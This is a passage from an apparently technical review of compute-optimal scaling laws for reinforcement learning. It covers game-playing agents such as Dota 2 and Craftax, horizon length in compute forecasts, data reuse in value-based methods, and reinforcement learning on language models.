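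The definition of I also fixes b. At the best split, the two penalties keep a constant ratio, so both shrink as C^(−α_N α_E / (α_N + α_E)). I equals C there, so b must be α_N α_E / (α_N + α_E), which is 0.245 for this game. A similar argument fixes the product of N_c and E_c. This leaves three of the five constants free. Hilton and colleagues fitted them together with a rising curve that converts return into intrinsic performance.

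That curve ends at the highest return in the data. The method can show how large a model should be, but not what score a bigger budget would produce. Zheng and colleagues later tried to address this limitation with a kind of Elo rating for single agents.

Two of the games had a smooth measure of their own to check against. In CoinRun, an agent either reaches a coin or fails, and the ratio of failures to successes fell as a power of intrinsic performance once agents succeeded at least two thirds of the time. In Dota 2, a complex battle game that the agents played one against one, the measure was a rating similar to Elo. The fits agreed closely except among the strongest Dota 2 agents, whose ratings may have been approaching a ceiling. Two ways of fitting that ceiling put it at 35 and 54 on the rating scale, so it is about as uncertain as the floor in text.

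### Similar exponents, very different amounts of data

Hilton and colleagues trained agents on three games from the Procgen collection (CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot), on Dota 2, and on a toy task that rewards the agent for correctly naming the handwritten digit it sees at each step. They varied network width and used PPO, a common on-policy algorithm, or a close relative. The Procgen runs lasted 200 million transitions and the Dota 2 runs 14 to 83 billion.

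The allocation exponent was 0.40 to 0.65 in Procgen, 0.66 to 0.80 in the digit task, and about 0.76 in Dota 2. The table applies the fitted constants to a network of 100,000 parameters and shows how long to train it before a larger network becomes the better use of compute.

| Task | Allocation exponent | FLOPs per parameter per transition | Training compute (FLOPs) | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
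| Digits, shortest horizon | 0.80 | 24 | 2.7 × 10^13 | 11 million |
| Digits, longest horizon | 0.66 | 24 | 6.9 × 10^13 | 29 million |
| StarPilot, hard | 0.54 | 2,136 | 6.7 × 10^15 | 31 million |
| CoinRun, easy | 0.46 | 2,136 | 2.1 × 10^16 | 98 million |
| FruitBot, easy | 0.40 | 2,136 | 3.6 × 10^16 | 168 million |
| Dota 2 | 0.76 | 8 | 5.5 × 10^16 | 69 billion |

The exponents differ by at most a factor of two, but the amounts of training differ by factors of thousands. Hilton and colleagues report that a model of the same size needs about 2,000 times as much training compute on Dota 2 as on the digit task, although the two exponents are nearly the same. In transitions, the gap is about 6,000 times, because the digit network does three times as much computation per parameter at each step.

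For Dota 2, the best training length is about 690,000 transitions per parameter, compared with 20 tokens per parameter in the Chinchilla rule. Such ratios do not carry over between tasks. Even within Dota 2 the ratio would change with the compute budget C, since the optimal parameter count grows as C^0.76 and the number of transitions only as C^0.24.

The table also shows that compute can be a misleading measure of how much experience a task requires. In FLOPs, FruitBot is almost as demanding as Dota 2, but it needs only 1/400 as many transitions. The Procgen agents use convolutional networks, which apply the same parameters at many places in an image and so do far more arithmetic per parameter. Hilton and colleagues suggest measuring the size of such networks in FLOPs per forward pass. With this measure, the best sizes for networks scaled by width and networks scaled by depth became much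 more alike.

### How firm are the exponents?

The range of 0.40 to 0.80 includes 0.5, which some theories predict for every kind of data. Hilton and colleagues consider their results inconclusive on whether careful measurement would give 0.5 everywhere, and their measurements justify that caution. When they made the Procgen networks deeper instead of wider, the exponent for hard CoinRun rose from 0.43 to 0.63 and the one for easy StarPilot fell from 0.65 to 0.51. These shifts are nearly as large as the spread between the Procgen games, so the spread may have little to do with the games themselves. Replacing intrinsic performance with the failure ratio also moved the exponent for easy CoinRun from 0.46 to 0.53.

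Learning curves in reinforcement learning are also very noisy. Hilton and colleagues chose games with relatively steady curves and ran each Procgen set-up three times, but they had the resources for only one run per model size in Dota 2. The formula did not fit the start of training, so they discarded at least the first 1/64 of each Procgen run and more elsewhere. In the digit task, fits to the early, middle and late parts of training gave different exponents.

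They worried most about the learning-rate schedule because, like Kaplan and colleagues, they took the results for small budgets from partway through long runs. To reduce the resulting error, they searched for a schedule that worked well at many budgets, in which the batch size grew roughly as E^0.84. In text, uncounted parameters and poor tuning of small models turned out to matter more than the schedule.

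Both of these could matter here too. Hilton and colleagues tuned the learning rate at every model size for Dota 2, but for Procgen and the digit task they tuned it at one size and used a rule of thumb for the others. Their parameter count for Dota 2 also leaves out the embedding layer, so the smallest network is counted as having only 512 parameters. If that layer is large compared with the small networks, the true exponent for Dota 2 is lower than 0.76, just as the exponent for text was lower once the omitted embeddings were counted.

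None of these problems could plausibly produce a difference of several thousand times in the amount of training. That difference needs another explanation.

### Why a longer horizon takes more data

Hilton and colleagues propose that tasks differ in how far ahead the agent must look. A policy-gradient algorithm makes an action more likely if the rewards after it are higher than expected. It multiplies a reward that arrives n steps later by γ^n, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at zero, only the immediate reward counts. With γ near 1, an action gets credit for rewards hundreds of steps later, including many that it did nothing to cause. The horizon length h expresses this as a number of steps:

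γ = 1 − 2 / (h + 1)

The digit task isolates the effect. Each digit is drawn at random, so naming one correctly has no influence on later rewards, and everything after the immediate reward is noise. The variance of this noise is the variance of a single reward multiplied by

γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … = γ² / (1 − γ²) = (h + 1/h − 2) / 4

The multiplier is 0 when h is 1, about 31.5 when h is 128 and about 63.5 when h is 256. Once h is large, doubling the horizon doubles the noise. The gradient also varies for a reason that has nothing to do with the horizon, because each batch contains only some of the possible digits and guesses. Its total variance is therefore approximately

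Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

where Σ and Π depend on the network and on how far training has progressed, but not on h.

If the variance is c times as large, a batch c times as large cancels the difference. The number of transitions needed to reach a given skill level should therefore be a constant plus an amount proportional to h. Hilton and colleagues tested this by counting the transitions agents needed to name 99% of the digits correctly, for horizons from 1 to 256. The results lay close to a straight line with an intercept, though less so for large networks and short horizons. At the shortest horizons, agents needed slightly fewer transitions as h grew, which the theory cannot explain and which probably reflects poor training settings.

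When the horizon is long enough for the proportional part to dominate, doubling the horizon doubles the training that a model of any size needs. The best model size still grows with the same power of compute, but each size becomes the best choice only at twice the compute. A difference in horizon could therefore change the coefficient greatly without changing the exponent.

In the digit task, the exponent fell from 0.80 at the shortest horizon to 0.66 at the longest. Hilton and colleagues attribute this at least partly to runs that ended too early. At long horizons, the larger networks had not yet reached the budgets at which they would be the best choice, so the low exponents are probably underestimates. The horizon also had a modest effect on the coefficient. Going from a horizon of 1 to 256 increased the best training length for a 100,000-parameter network by only 2.5 times.

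The experiment therefore demonstrates a mechanism but does not show that it explains the Dota 2 results. The derivation requires each step to be independent of the one before, but in most games an agent's actions determine what it sees next. The experiment also leaves out exploration, since an agent naming digits never has to discover a long sequence of moves before it earns a reward. Hilton and colleagues speculate that what matters in real games is the delay between the actions an agent is currently learning and their rewards, and that the discount rate sets only an upper limit.

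### Horizon length in forecasts

This question drew attention because a well-known forecast depended on it. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. One part of the forecast assumes a network about as computationally powerful as the human brain and calculates

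training compute = FLOPs per second of experience × seconds per horizon × number of horizons

The "effective horizon" is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model helped. Each horizon counts as one data point, and the number of data points grows as a power of the parameter count. Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible and called horizon length the largest source of uncertainty. Epoch AI's summary of the forecast gives central estimates of about 10^32 FLOPs for horizons of up to 17 minutes and about 10^37 FLOPs for horizons of 12 days to 32 years.

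The results of Hilton and colleagues support two of the assumptions, that the best model size also follows a power law in reinforcement learning and that the amount of data per parameter varies enormously between tasks. But data needs included a constant part, so they were not proportional to the horizon. A comment on the paper in *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* explains that a long horizon therefore needs less data than Cotra's multiplication implies, though rare rewards, which the digit task lacks, could raise the requirement again.

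In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a researcher at Epoch AI doubts that the multiplier is usable in practice. Developers can train a model mostly on short tasks and only briefly on long ones, as they do when they pretrain a language model on next-token prediction before reinforcement learning. Multiplying all the training by the longest horizon would then greatly overstate the compute needed.

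Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, argues that the choice of horizon made little difference to the forecast date and that the serious error was assuming algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. The retrospective estimates that effective compute, which combines hardware, spending and better algorithms, grows by a factor of 10.7 a year. At that rate, the gap between 10^32 and 10^37 FLOPs takes about five years to close, so the horizon still has some effect.

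### When the game itself costs compute

So far C has covered only the network. Running the game also takes compute, and some simulators take more than the agent does. Hilton and colleagues express this cost as N_e, the size of a network that would cost as much per transition as the game. The total cost is then

C = (N + N_e) × E

Enlarging the network by 1% now raises the cost of each transition by less than 1%, because the game's share does not change. The condition for the best split becomes

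(1 + N_e / N) × α_N × (N_c / N)^α_N = α_E × (E_c / E)^α_E

When the network is much larger than N_e, the bracket is close to 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier law. When it is much smaller, the bracket is large and the formula favours a bigger network. Suppose the game takes as much compute to run as a network of 100,000 parameters, and the agent has 10,000. Doubling the agent's size raises the compute per transition from 110,000 units to 120,000, an increase of only 9%. Hilton and colleagues conclude that it is usually inefficient to train an agent from scratch with a network that takes much less compute to run than its environment.

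The same reasoning applies to a robot, where each transition takes time and wears the hardware. Neumann and Gros found that larger agents played better than smaller ones after seeing the same number of positions, so a larger network can partly make up for scarce experience. In hard StarPilot, the fitted law suggests that an infinitely wide network would need about half as many transitions to match the final performance of the largest network Hilton and colleagues trained. It would still need about 18 million transitions to average 20 points, roughly 10,000 times as many as a person does, though a person already knows how to recognise objects on a screen.

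## Can a reinforcement-learning budget be planned from small runs?

In two games, small training runs predicted the results of much larger ones fairly well. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind fitted laws for training settings, model size and skill, then tested them on runs with 10 and 100 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Their measure of skill can be used to forecast how well a larger agent will play, unlike Hilton and colleagues' measure, intrinsic performance.

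The laws failed over one range of budgets, for a reason that does not arise when training on text. Methods that store and replay transitions also scale predictably, but they add a third quantity to the budget, how often to reuse the data.

### Settings first, then size

Zheng and colleagues used A2C, a simple on-policy algorithm. It trains a policy and an estimate of future reward together, and uses the estimate as a benchmark for each action. The agents play many copies of a game at once and learn after every 16 steps.

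One of the games was StarPilot, which Hilton and colleagues had also used. The other was Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights through nine randomly generated floors. It has 65 achievements worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points each, for a maximum score of 226 (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024, *Craftax*).

Poor settings for small models had distorted the 2020 scaling study, so Zheng and colleagues tuned learning rate and batch size before they compared model sizes. They tried 49 combinations of the two on four model sizes, at budgets from 10^14 to 10^17 FLOPs. The best batch size grew with the compute budget C, as C^0.39 in StarPilot and C^0.26 in Craftax, while the best learning rate barely changed. When they fitted these rules without the 10^17 runs, the settings predicted for that budget scored 63.5 points in Craftax, against 64.8 for the best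 settings they found.

They then trained models of many widths at each of several budgets, with ten repeats per width, and drew isoFLOP curves. They measured model size as M, the training FLOPs per frame, where a frame is one transition. Compute is then C = M × D, and the best sizes followed

M = 5.3 × C^0.44 for StarPilot

M = 0.53 × C^0.43 for Craftax

With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore use a network about 2.7 times as large and train it on about 3.7 times as many frames. Hilton and colleagues had found a higher exponent, 0.54, for the hard version of StarPilot, using a different algorithm and less tuning.

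### Contests between agents that never meet

To get Elo ratings from single-player games, Zheng and colleagues set aside 1,024 game worlds and had every trained agent play all of them. For each pair of agents, they counted the higher score in each world as a win and a tie as half a win. They fitted Elo ratings to the resulting win rates, with the rating of a randomly acting agent set to zero.

The higher score wins such a contest regardless of the margin, so a sudden jump in points can't distort the Elo scale. Elo rose by about 241 points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. An agent with ten times the compute should therefore win in about four worlds out of five. A straight line fitted to average return predicted larger runs poorly in StarPilot, and in Craftax it did not even fit the small runs.

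| | StarPilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted best size at 10^18 FLOPs (FLOPs per frame) | 4.85 × 10^8 | 2.73 × 10^7 |
| Best size found at 10^18 | 3.69 × 10^8 | 2.65 × 10^7 |
| Predicted Elo at 10^18 | 1,152 | 2,043 |
| Best Elo found at 10^18 | 1,111 | 2,088 |
| Predicted Elo at 10^19 | 1,392 | 2,267 |
| Elo reached at 10^19 | 1,312 | 2,186 |

The law overestimated the best model size by 31% in StarPilot and 3% in Craftax. The StarPilot error lowered performance by only 8 Elo points, because performance changes little near the best size, as it does for text models. Since the predicted size was too large, the error does not support raising the exponent towards 0.5.

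At 10^19 FLOPs, both agents scored about 80 Elo points below the fitted line, a level it predicts for less than half the compute. The Craftax result is more worrying because going from 10^18 to 10^19 FLOPs at the recommended sizes added 123 points instead of the expected 224, while StarPilot gained 210 of an expected 241. Zheng and colleagues trained only one model size at 10^19 FLOPs, so we can't tell whether progress was slowing or the recommended size and settings were wrong.

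An Elo rating also measures an agent only relative to others in its group, so a developer can't use the forecast to tell whether an agent will finish a task.

### The Craftax record

For the largest Craftax run, the formula gives

M = 0.53 × (10^19)^0.43 ≈ 7.8 × 10^7 FLOPs per frame

D = 10^19 / (7.8 × 10^7) ≈ 1.3 × 10^11 frames

That is about 130 billion frames. The actual run used 135 billion, and rounding in the printed exponent is enough to explain the difference. The agent averaged 54.0% of the maximum score, or about 122 points. The previous record was 20.6%, reached in 4 billion frames by Hamon's *transformerXL_PPO_JAX* (2024), which trains a transformer to play the game.

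More frames alone would probably not have been enough. When Matthews and colleagues trained a fixed network with memory for 10 billion frames instead of 1 billion, it barely improved. Zheng and colleagues' best agents at 10^17 FLOPs had already reached 29% of the maximum, and a model of the recommended size would train on only about 9 billion frames at that budget.

The record applies to trained networks. In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*, Gallego (2026) gave coding agents access to Craftax's source code and had them write and refine an ordinary program to play the game. The program reaches the last floor in about half of new worlds.

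### When one skill replaces another

The Craftax law does not hold at small budgets. Zheng and colleagues compared two model sizes between 3 × 10^13 and 10^15 FLOPs and found that the better size changed twice. The larger model was ahead at 10^14 FLOPs, behind at 3 × 10^14 and ahead again at 10^15. Someone with only the first two results would have concluded that more compute calls for a smaller network.

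They trace this to a rule of the game. On most floors the player must defeat eight enemies to open the way down, but on the first floor the way down to the dungeon is always open. It is hard to reach because stone surrounds it, so agents learn to fight first. Up to 10^14 FLOPs, agents of both sizes earned points from fighting and seldom entered the dungeon. At 3 × 10^14 FLOPs, they had learned to enter it and had stopped fighting on the way.

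Zheng and colleagues conjecture that an agent needs more capacity to add a skill, but can reuse the capacity it has when it swaps one skill for another. Swapping would then favor the smaller model, which sees more frames for the same compute. The success rates for each achievement fit this conjecture, but Zheng and colleagues did not test it by changing the rule. Matthews and colleagues had seen the same trade two years earlier with other algorithms. Their agents defeated fewer zombies as training went on, and the agents that entered the dungeon most often defeated the fewest.

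Zheng and colleagues compare the pattern to ray interference, which Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, described in a much simpler problem. An agent faces one of two situations and must choose the right action for each. Let J₁ and J₂ be its probabilities of choosing correctly. The two skills share a parameter, so improving one tends to harm the other. If the agent learns from its own attempts, its first skill changes in proportion to

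2u₁² − u₁u₂, where u = J × (1 − J)

The factor J appears because the agent learns from a correct action only when it happens to try one. Suppose J₁ is 0.1 and J₂ is 0.3. Then u₁ is 0.09 and u₂ is 0.21, so the weaker skill gets worse at a rate of 0.003 while the stronger one improves at a rate of 0.069. Once the agent has mastered the stronger skill, it rarely tries the right action in the other situation, and learning almost stops. When more skills competed, Schaul and colleagues found several such plateaus, each taking exponentially longer to escape than the one before.

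If a teacher instead supplies the right answer every time, as text does in next-token prediction, the factor J drops out of the learning signal. From the same starting point, both skills then improve, at rates of 0.099 and 0.105. The skills still interfere, but the weaker one gets a strong signal even when the model would rarely have chosen correctly, and the plateaus disappear.

A language model also can't avoid the text it predicts badly, whereas a Craftax agent can walk past its enemies and still raise its total score. The language model's loss includes every token, so dropping a skill raises the loss each time the text requires that skill, and a larger body of text requires more capacity.

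Schaul and colleagues' example explains why one skill can suppress another, but not why a smaller network should outperform a larger one, so it supports only part of the conjecture. Even so, Zheng and colleagues, who tested only A2C, doubt that one scaling law can cover all of reinforcement learning, because the pattern depends on how a game's rules and rewards interact with the learning algorithm.

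### Reusing transitions

A person making five moves a second would take about 850 years to play 135 billion frames. Collecting that many frames is practical in a fast simulator but not on a robot. Value-based methods need less new data because they replay stored transitions.

These methods train a network, Q, to estimate the return that will follow an action. Suppose an agent in state s took action a, received reward r and arrived in state s′. The network should then satisfy

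Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ × Q_old(s′, a′)

where a′ is the policy's next action, γ is the discount rate and Q_old is a slightly older copy of the network. The right-hand side is the target, and training reduces the squared gap between the two sides, called the temporal-difference (TD) error.

The updates-to-data ratio, σ, is the number of training steps per new transition. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, write the training compute as

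C ≈ 10 × N × B × σ × D

where B is the batch size and D counts only new transitions. The multiplier is 10 instead of 6 because each update needs three forward passes and one backward pass. With σ at 1 and batches of 128, the network processes each stored transition 128 times on average, far more repetition than is useful for text.

Rybkin and colleagues kept the model size fixed and measured how many transitions an agent needed to reach a given return. On a set of simulated robot tasks called the DeepMind Control Suite, they found

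D = D_min × (1 + (σ / 0.45)^−0.74)

The best batch size shrank as σ^−0.47 and the best learning rate as σ^−0.26. Together, these rules give the exchange rate between data and compute:

| Updates per new transition (σ) | New transitions needed | Best batch size | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 86% | 72% | 124% |
| 4 | 77% | 52% | 161% |
| 8 | 72% | 38% | 217% |

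No amount of reuse brings the need for data below 64% of the first row. Where a developer should stop depends on the price of a transition, so Rybkin and colleagues define a total budget

F = C + δD

where δ is the cost of one transition, expressed in FLOPs. As the budget grew, the best σ fell as F^−0.53, which means that richer projects should collect more data and reuse it less. The trend also held for the two largest budgets, which they had left out of the fit.

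### Why small networks need small batches

Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, let the model size vary as well. The best batch size then depended on both quantities. For a simulated humanoid learning to crawl, their fit was

B = 1,681 / (σ^0.30 × (1 + 6.01 × 10^7 × N^−1.12))

| Parameters | Best batch, σ = 1 | Best batch, σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 135 | 72 |
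| 10 million | 899 | 482 |
| 100 million | 1,577 | 845 |

In language modelling, model size has little direct effect on the critical batch size. It matters here because the network helps produce its own training targets. A small network can't separate its estimates for different situations, so correcting some makes others worse, including some that later serve as targets. A large batch makes each update more precise, so the network fits these poor targets more closely. The noise in a small batch weakens this effect.

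In small networks, larger batches lowered the error on stored transitions but eventually raised it on transitions kept out of training. Fu and colleagues call this TD-overfitting. Larger networks did better on both sets, so this differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a network has enough capacity to memorise its data.

To check that the targets caused the problem, they trained a second network to copy the first network's targets without influencing them. Even a large second network had a high error on unseen transitions when the first was small, while a small second network did fairly well when the first was large.

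Developers don't need to follow the batch rule exactly. Its typical error was 49%, but a batch two to four times too large raised the number of transitions needed by only about 18%.

### Three quantities to divide

A developer using these methods has to choose the model size, the number of new transitions and the amount of reuse. Fu and colleagues connect them with a formula that resembles the Chinchilla law, except that it predicts the data needed for a fixed return:

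D = D_min + (a / σ)^α + (b / N)^β

Here a and b are fitted constants, and α and β are not the loss exponents for text. The cheapest way to get by with a given number of transitions is where

α × (a / σ)^α = β × (b / N)^β

so N should grow as σ^(α/β). Their average fit for six hard control tasks shows the trade-off:

| σ | Parameters | New transitions | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1.36 million | 1 |
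| 1 | 2 million | 1.17 million | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1 million | 1.15 million | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2 million | 0.96 million | 2.8 |
| 8 | 1 million | 0.96 million | 5.7 |

Doubling both network size and reuse saves as much data as increasing reuse eightfold, and it takes half the compute. Enlarging the network alone could not save that much, because even an infinitely large network would need 1.03 million transitions at σ = 1. All the runs used for this fit had the same batch size, so better tuning might change the figures.

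Fu and colleagues counted each transition as 10^11 FLOPs in these tasks, to reflect the time it takes to collect. By the compute formula of Rybkin and colleagues, the network in the first row uses only about 1.3 × 10^9 FLOPs per new transition. Data therefore makes up nearly all of the total, and doubling both network size and reuse lowers that total by about 26%. If only the network's compute counted, the first row would have the lowest total.

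The best balance differs greatly between tasks. According to the fitted exponents, a developer who doubles σ should enlarge the network by 15% for the crawling task but sixfold for making the same humanoid stand. On four tasks, the formula predicted the data needed with an average error of 10% for the combinations used to fit it and 18% for larger networks or more reuse. Scaling only the reuse required 26% more data than scaling both, and scaling only the model required 11% more. Fu and colleagues therefore suggest enlarging the model first, with a mild increase in reuse.

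The exact split for a given total budget could not be predicted. On the crawling task, the best data reuse (σ) and model size remained unpredictable even with at least 50 repeats of each combination. The total compute and data were much easier to predict, because many combinations of σ and model size required nearly the same amount.

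## What is the best split when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning on language models has no known equivalent of the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The best split depends on the model, the problems and the measure of success. Two trends have held up so far. As the budget grows, it works best to sample more attempts at each problem, up to a limit, and to give reinforcement learning a larger share of all training compute. The evidence for the second trend comes mainly from small models that play chess.

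The agents in the last two sections started with random parameters. A language model is pretrained before reinforcement learning begins, so it can solve some problems from the start. Researchers usually score it by its pass rate, which is the share of attempts that a program marks correct and so cannot exceed 1.

Generating rollouts takes about 2N operations per token and learning takes 6N, so generation accounts for a quarter of the total if the model learns from each token once. It can still occupy most of the hardware. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) assigned 64 of the 80 processors in a typical run to generation and 16 to learning. By these estimates, each learning processor carried out about 12 times as many operations as each generating one. Chips run far below their peak speed when a model generates one token at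 a time, which is also why Sardana and colleagues found serving users so expensive. A split can therefore differ greatly depending on whether it is measured in operations or processor-hours.

Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The attempt's advantage is then

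advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts at a problem are right, each right one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

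### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues describe the pass rate R on held-out problems with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, here in GPU-hours. R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. (A and B are unrelated to the constants in the Chinchilla formula.) The same law can be written as

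(R − R₀) / (A − R) = (C / C_mid)^B

The left side is the gain already made divided by the gain still to come. If B is 1, doubling the compute doubles this ratio. When compute is far above C_mid, the gap between R and the ceiling shrinks as a power of compute, as does the gap between the loss on text and its floor.

An invented example shows why the ceiling matters. Two training recipes both start at a pass rate of 0.20 and have a B of 1. The fast recipe has a ceiling of 0.50 and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours, while the slow one has a ceiling of 0.60 and a C_mid of 4,000 GPU-hours.

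| GPU-hours | Pass rate, fast recipe | Pass rate, slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 4,000 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 16,000 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 64,000 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The two recipes perform equally well at 8,000 GPU-hours. A developer who compared them at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the fast one and be eight points behind at 64,000. Khatri and colleagues saw the same kind of reversal in practice when small batches performed better early in training but worse later.

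The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. They excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours from their fits because the pass rate rises quickly at first and only later follows the fitted curve. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000. The curve had a ceiling of 0.645, and the measured pass rate levelled off near 0.65.

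A power law fitted to the same run did much worse. Fitted to data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that estimate to 0.74, while the sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. Estimates of the loss floor for text are unstable for a similar reason, since the data lie far from the floor.

### Which choices raise the ceiling?

Khatri and colleagues first changed a baseline recipe one choice at a time, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reverted each choice to its old setting in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Three repeats of ScaleRL gave ceilings within 0.015 of one another, so they treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise.

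| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts) | Much higher | Passed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its compute |
| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
| 32-bit arithmetic in the last layer | From 0.52 to 0.61 on the baseline, little within ScaleRL | No gain on the baseline |
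| A different loss function (CISPO instead of DAPO) | Much higher on the baseline, little within ScaleRL | Faster (B of 2.01 instead of 1.77) |
| Generating without pauses while the model updates | About the same | Much faster |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | About the same | About the same |

The precision of the arithmetic and the choice of loss function had large effects on the baseline but hardly any within ScaleRL. Both affect how training handles a mismatch between the processors that generate text and those that learn from it. These run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the learning rule depends on the ratio of those probabilities. More precise arithmetic reduces the mismatch. The CISPO loss caps the weight of a token whose ratio is too large but still learns from it, whereas the DAPO loss can drop the token.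 The two remedies probably overlap, so either one helps a weak recipe a lot but adds little to a recipe that already contains the other.

The same choice can therefore raise the ceiling of one recipe but only speed up another. The evidence that a choice raises the ceiling is strongest for model size, response length and batch size, which did so for the finished recipe in runs long enough to check the forecast.

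### How far ahead do the curves predict?

Few developers train long enough to see the curve flatten. Several groups therefore use a simpler, log-linear law:

R = R_ref + g × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

A straight line tangent to the sigmoid adds the same amount, g, to the pass rate for each tenfold increase in compute. For the slow recipe above, the tangent at the midpoint has a g of 0.23. At 8,000 GPU-hours, twice the midpoint compute, the line gives a pass rate of 0.469 and the sigmoid gives 0.467. At 64,000 GPU-hours, the line gives 0.68, which is above the ceiling, while the sigmoid gives 0.58.

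Doubling the compute is therefore a weak test of which curve is right, and most published tests extrapolate only about that far. Khatri and colleagues doubled the compute in their longest run and less than tripled it for Scout, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. In games, Zheng and colleagues checked their laws at 10 and 100 times the compute used to fit them.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared the two curves directly. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 in coding. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The predictions were reliable for mathematics benchmarks and for the average over all benchmarks, but less reliable for coding and planning, where scores fluctuated more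 during training.

The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other model levelled off as the sigmoid predicts. This test was harder than Khatri and colleagues' test in one respect, because the benchmarks did not come from the same collection as the training problems.

Ziheng Cheng and colleagues also derived both laws from a simplified model, in which training only shifts probability towards strategies that work. Both laws are approximations, and in this model their errors stay below 1% as long as the probability of choosing a working strategy changes by no more than 30 percentage points. A close fit over such a limited range is weak evidence of where the ceiling lies.

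### Rollouts, problems and steps

Within a run, a developer has to decide how many attempts to make at each problem. Three numbers multiply to give the total number of rollouts:

rollouts = attempts per problem × problems per step × steps

With 32 problems per step, a budget of about a million rollouts allows 4,096 steps at 8 attempts per problem, but only 64 steps at 512 attempts. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study this tradeoff in *IsoCompute Playbook*, with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the main experiments, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model either on easy problems, which it solved in 30% to 60% of attempts before training, or on hard ones, which it solved in at most about 6%.

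Runs with few attempts per problem improved quickly and then stalled, while runs with many attempts started slowly and continued to improve for longer. The best number of attempts therefore rose with the budget, then levelled off at about 512 on the easy problems and at a lower number on the hard ones. On the easy problems, even 2,048 attempts did no better than 512.

That last result is surprising, because hard problems seem to need more attempts. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 8 attempts have an 8% chance of including a success, compared with 47% for 64 attempts and 99% for 512. But the model almost never solves some problems in the hard set, however often it tries. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues argue that the compute is better used for more training steps, which improve the model on problems it already sometimes solves.

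They also explain why large groups help on easy problems, even though 8 attempts nearly always include both right and wrong answers. All the problems share the same parameters, so progress on one can undo progress on another, and some easy problems ended training with a pass rate near zero. Larger groups spread the improvement more evenly. If the model could learn each problem separately, theory would favour more steps over more attempts. The Craftax agents that learned to enter the dungeon but stopped fighting had a similar conflict between skills.

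The number of problems per step mattered less than the number of attempts. On the easy set, changing it moved the final score by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for the number of attempts. On the hard set, the figures were closer, at 2.2% and 3.1%. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues suggest setting the number of attempts according to the budget, choosing the fewest problems per step that keep training stable, and using the rest of the budget for more steps.

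Khatri and colleagues had found no such effect when they varied attempts per problem at a fixed batch size of 768 rollouts. The two results are compatible, since they tried only 8 to 32 attempts and suspected that differences would appear in much larger batches.

The limit of 512 also varies with the number of training problems and the model. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best number of attempts stopped rising at 256, and 512 led to overfitting. For the other two models, the score on easy problems had already levelled off or begun to fall at 128.

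### Which model to train, and on how many problems

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, asked how large the model should be. They trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Their "test loss" is the failure rate, 1 minus the pass rate, and has nothing to do with cross-entropy. It followed

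log(failure rate) = −k(N) × log C + a constant for each model size

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

A larger k means the same proportional increase in compute removes more of the failures. In the second equation, k grows with model size towards a maximum. Going from N₀ to 2N₀ parameters raises k from 50% to 67% of that maximum, but going from 8N₀ to 16N₀ raises it only from 89% to 94%.

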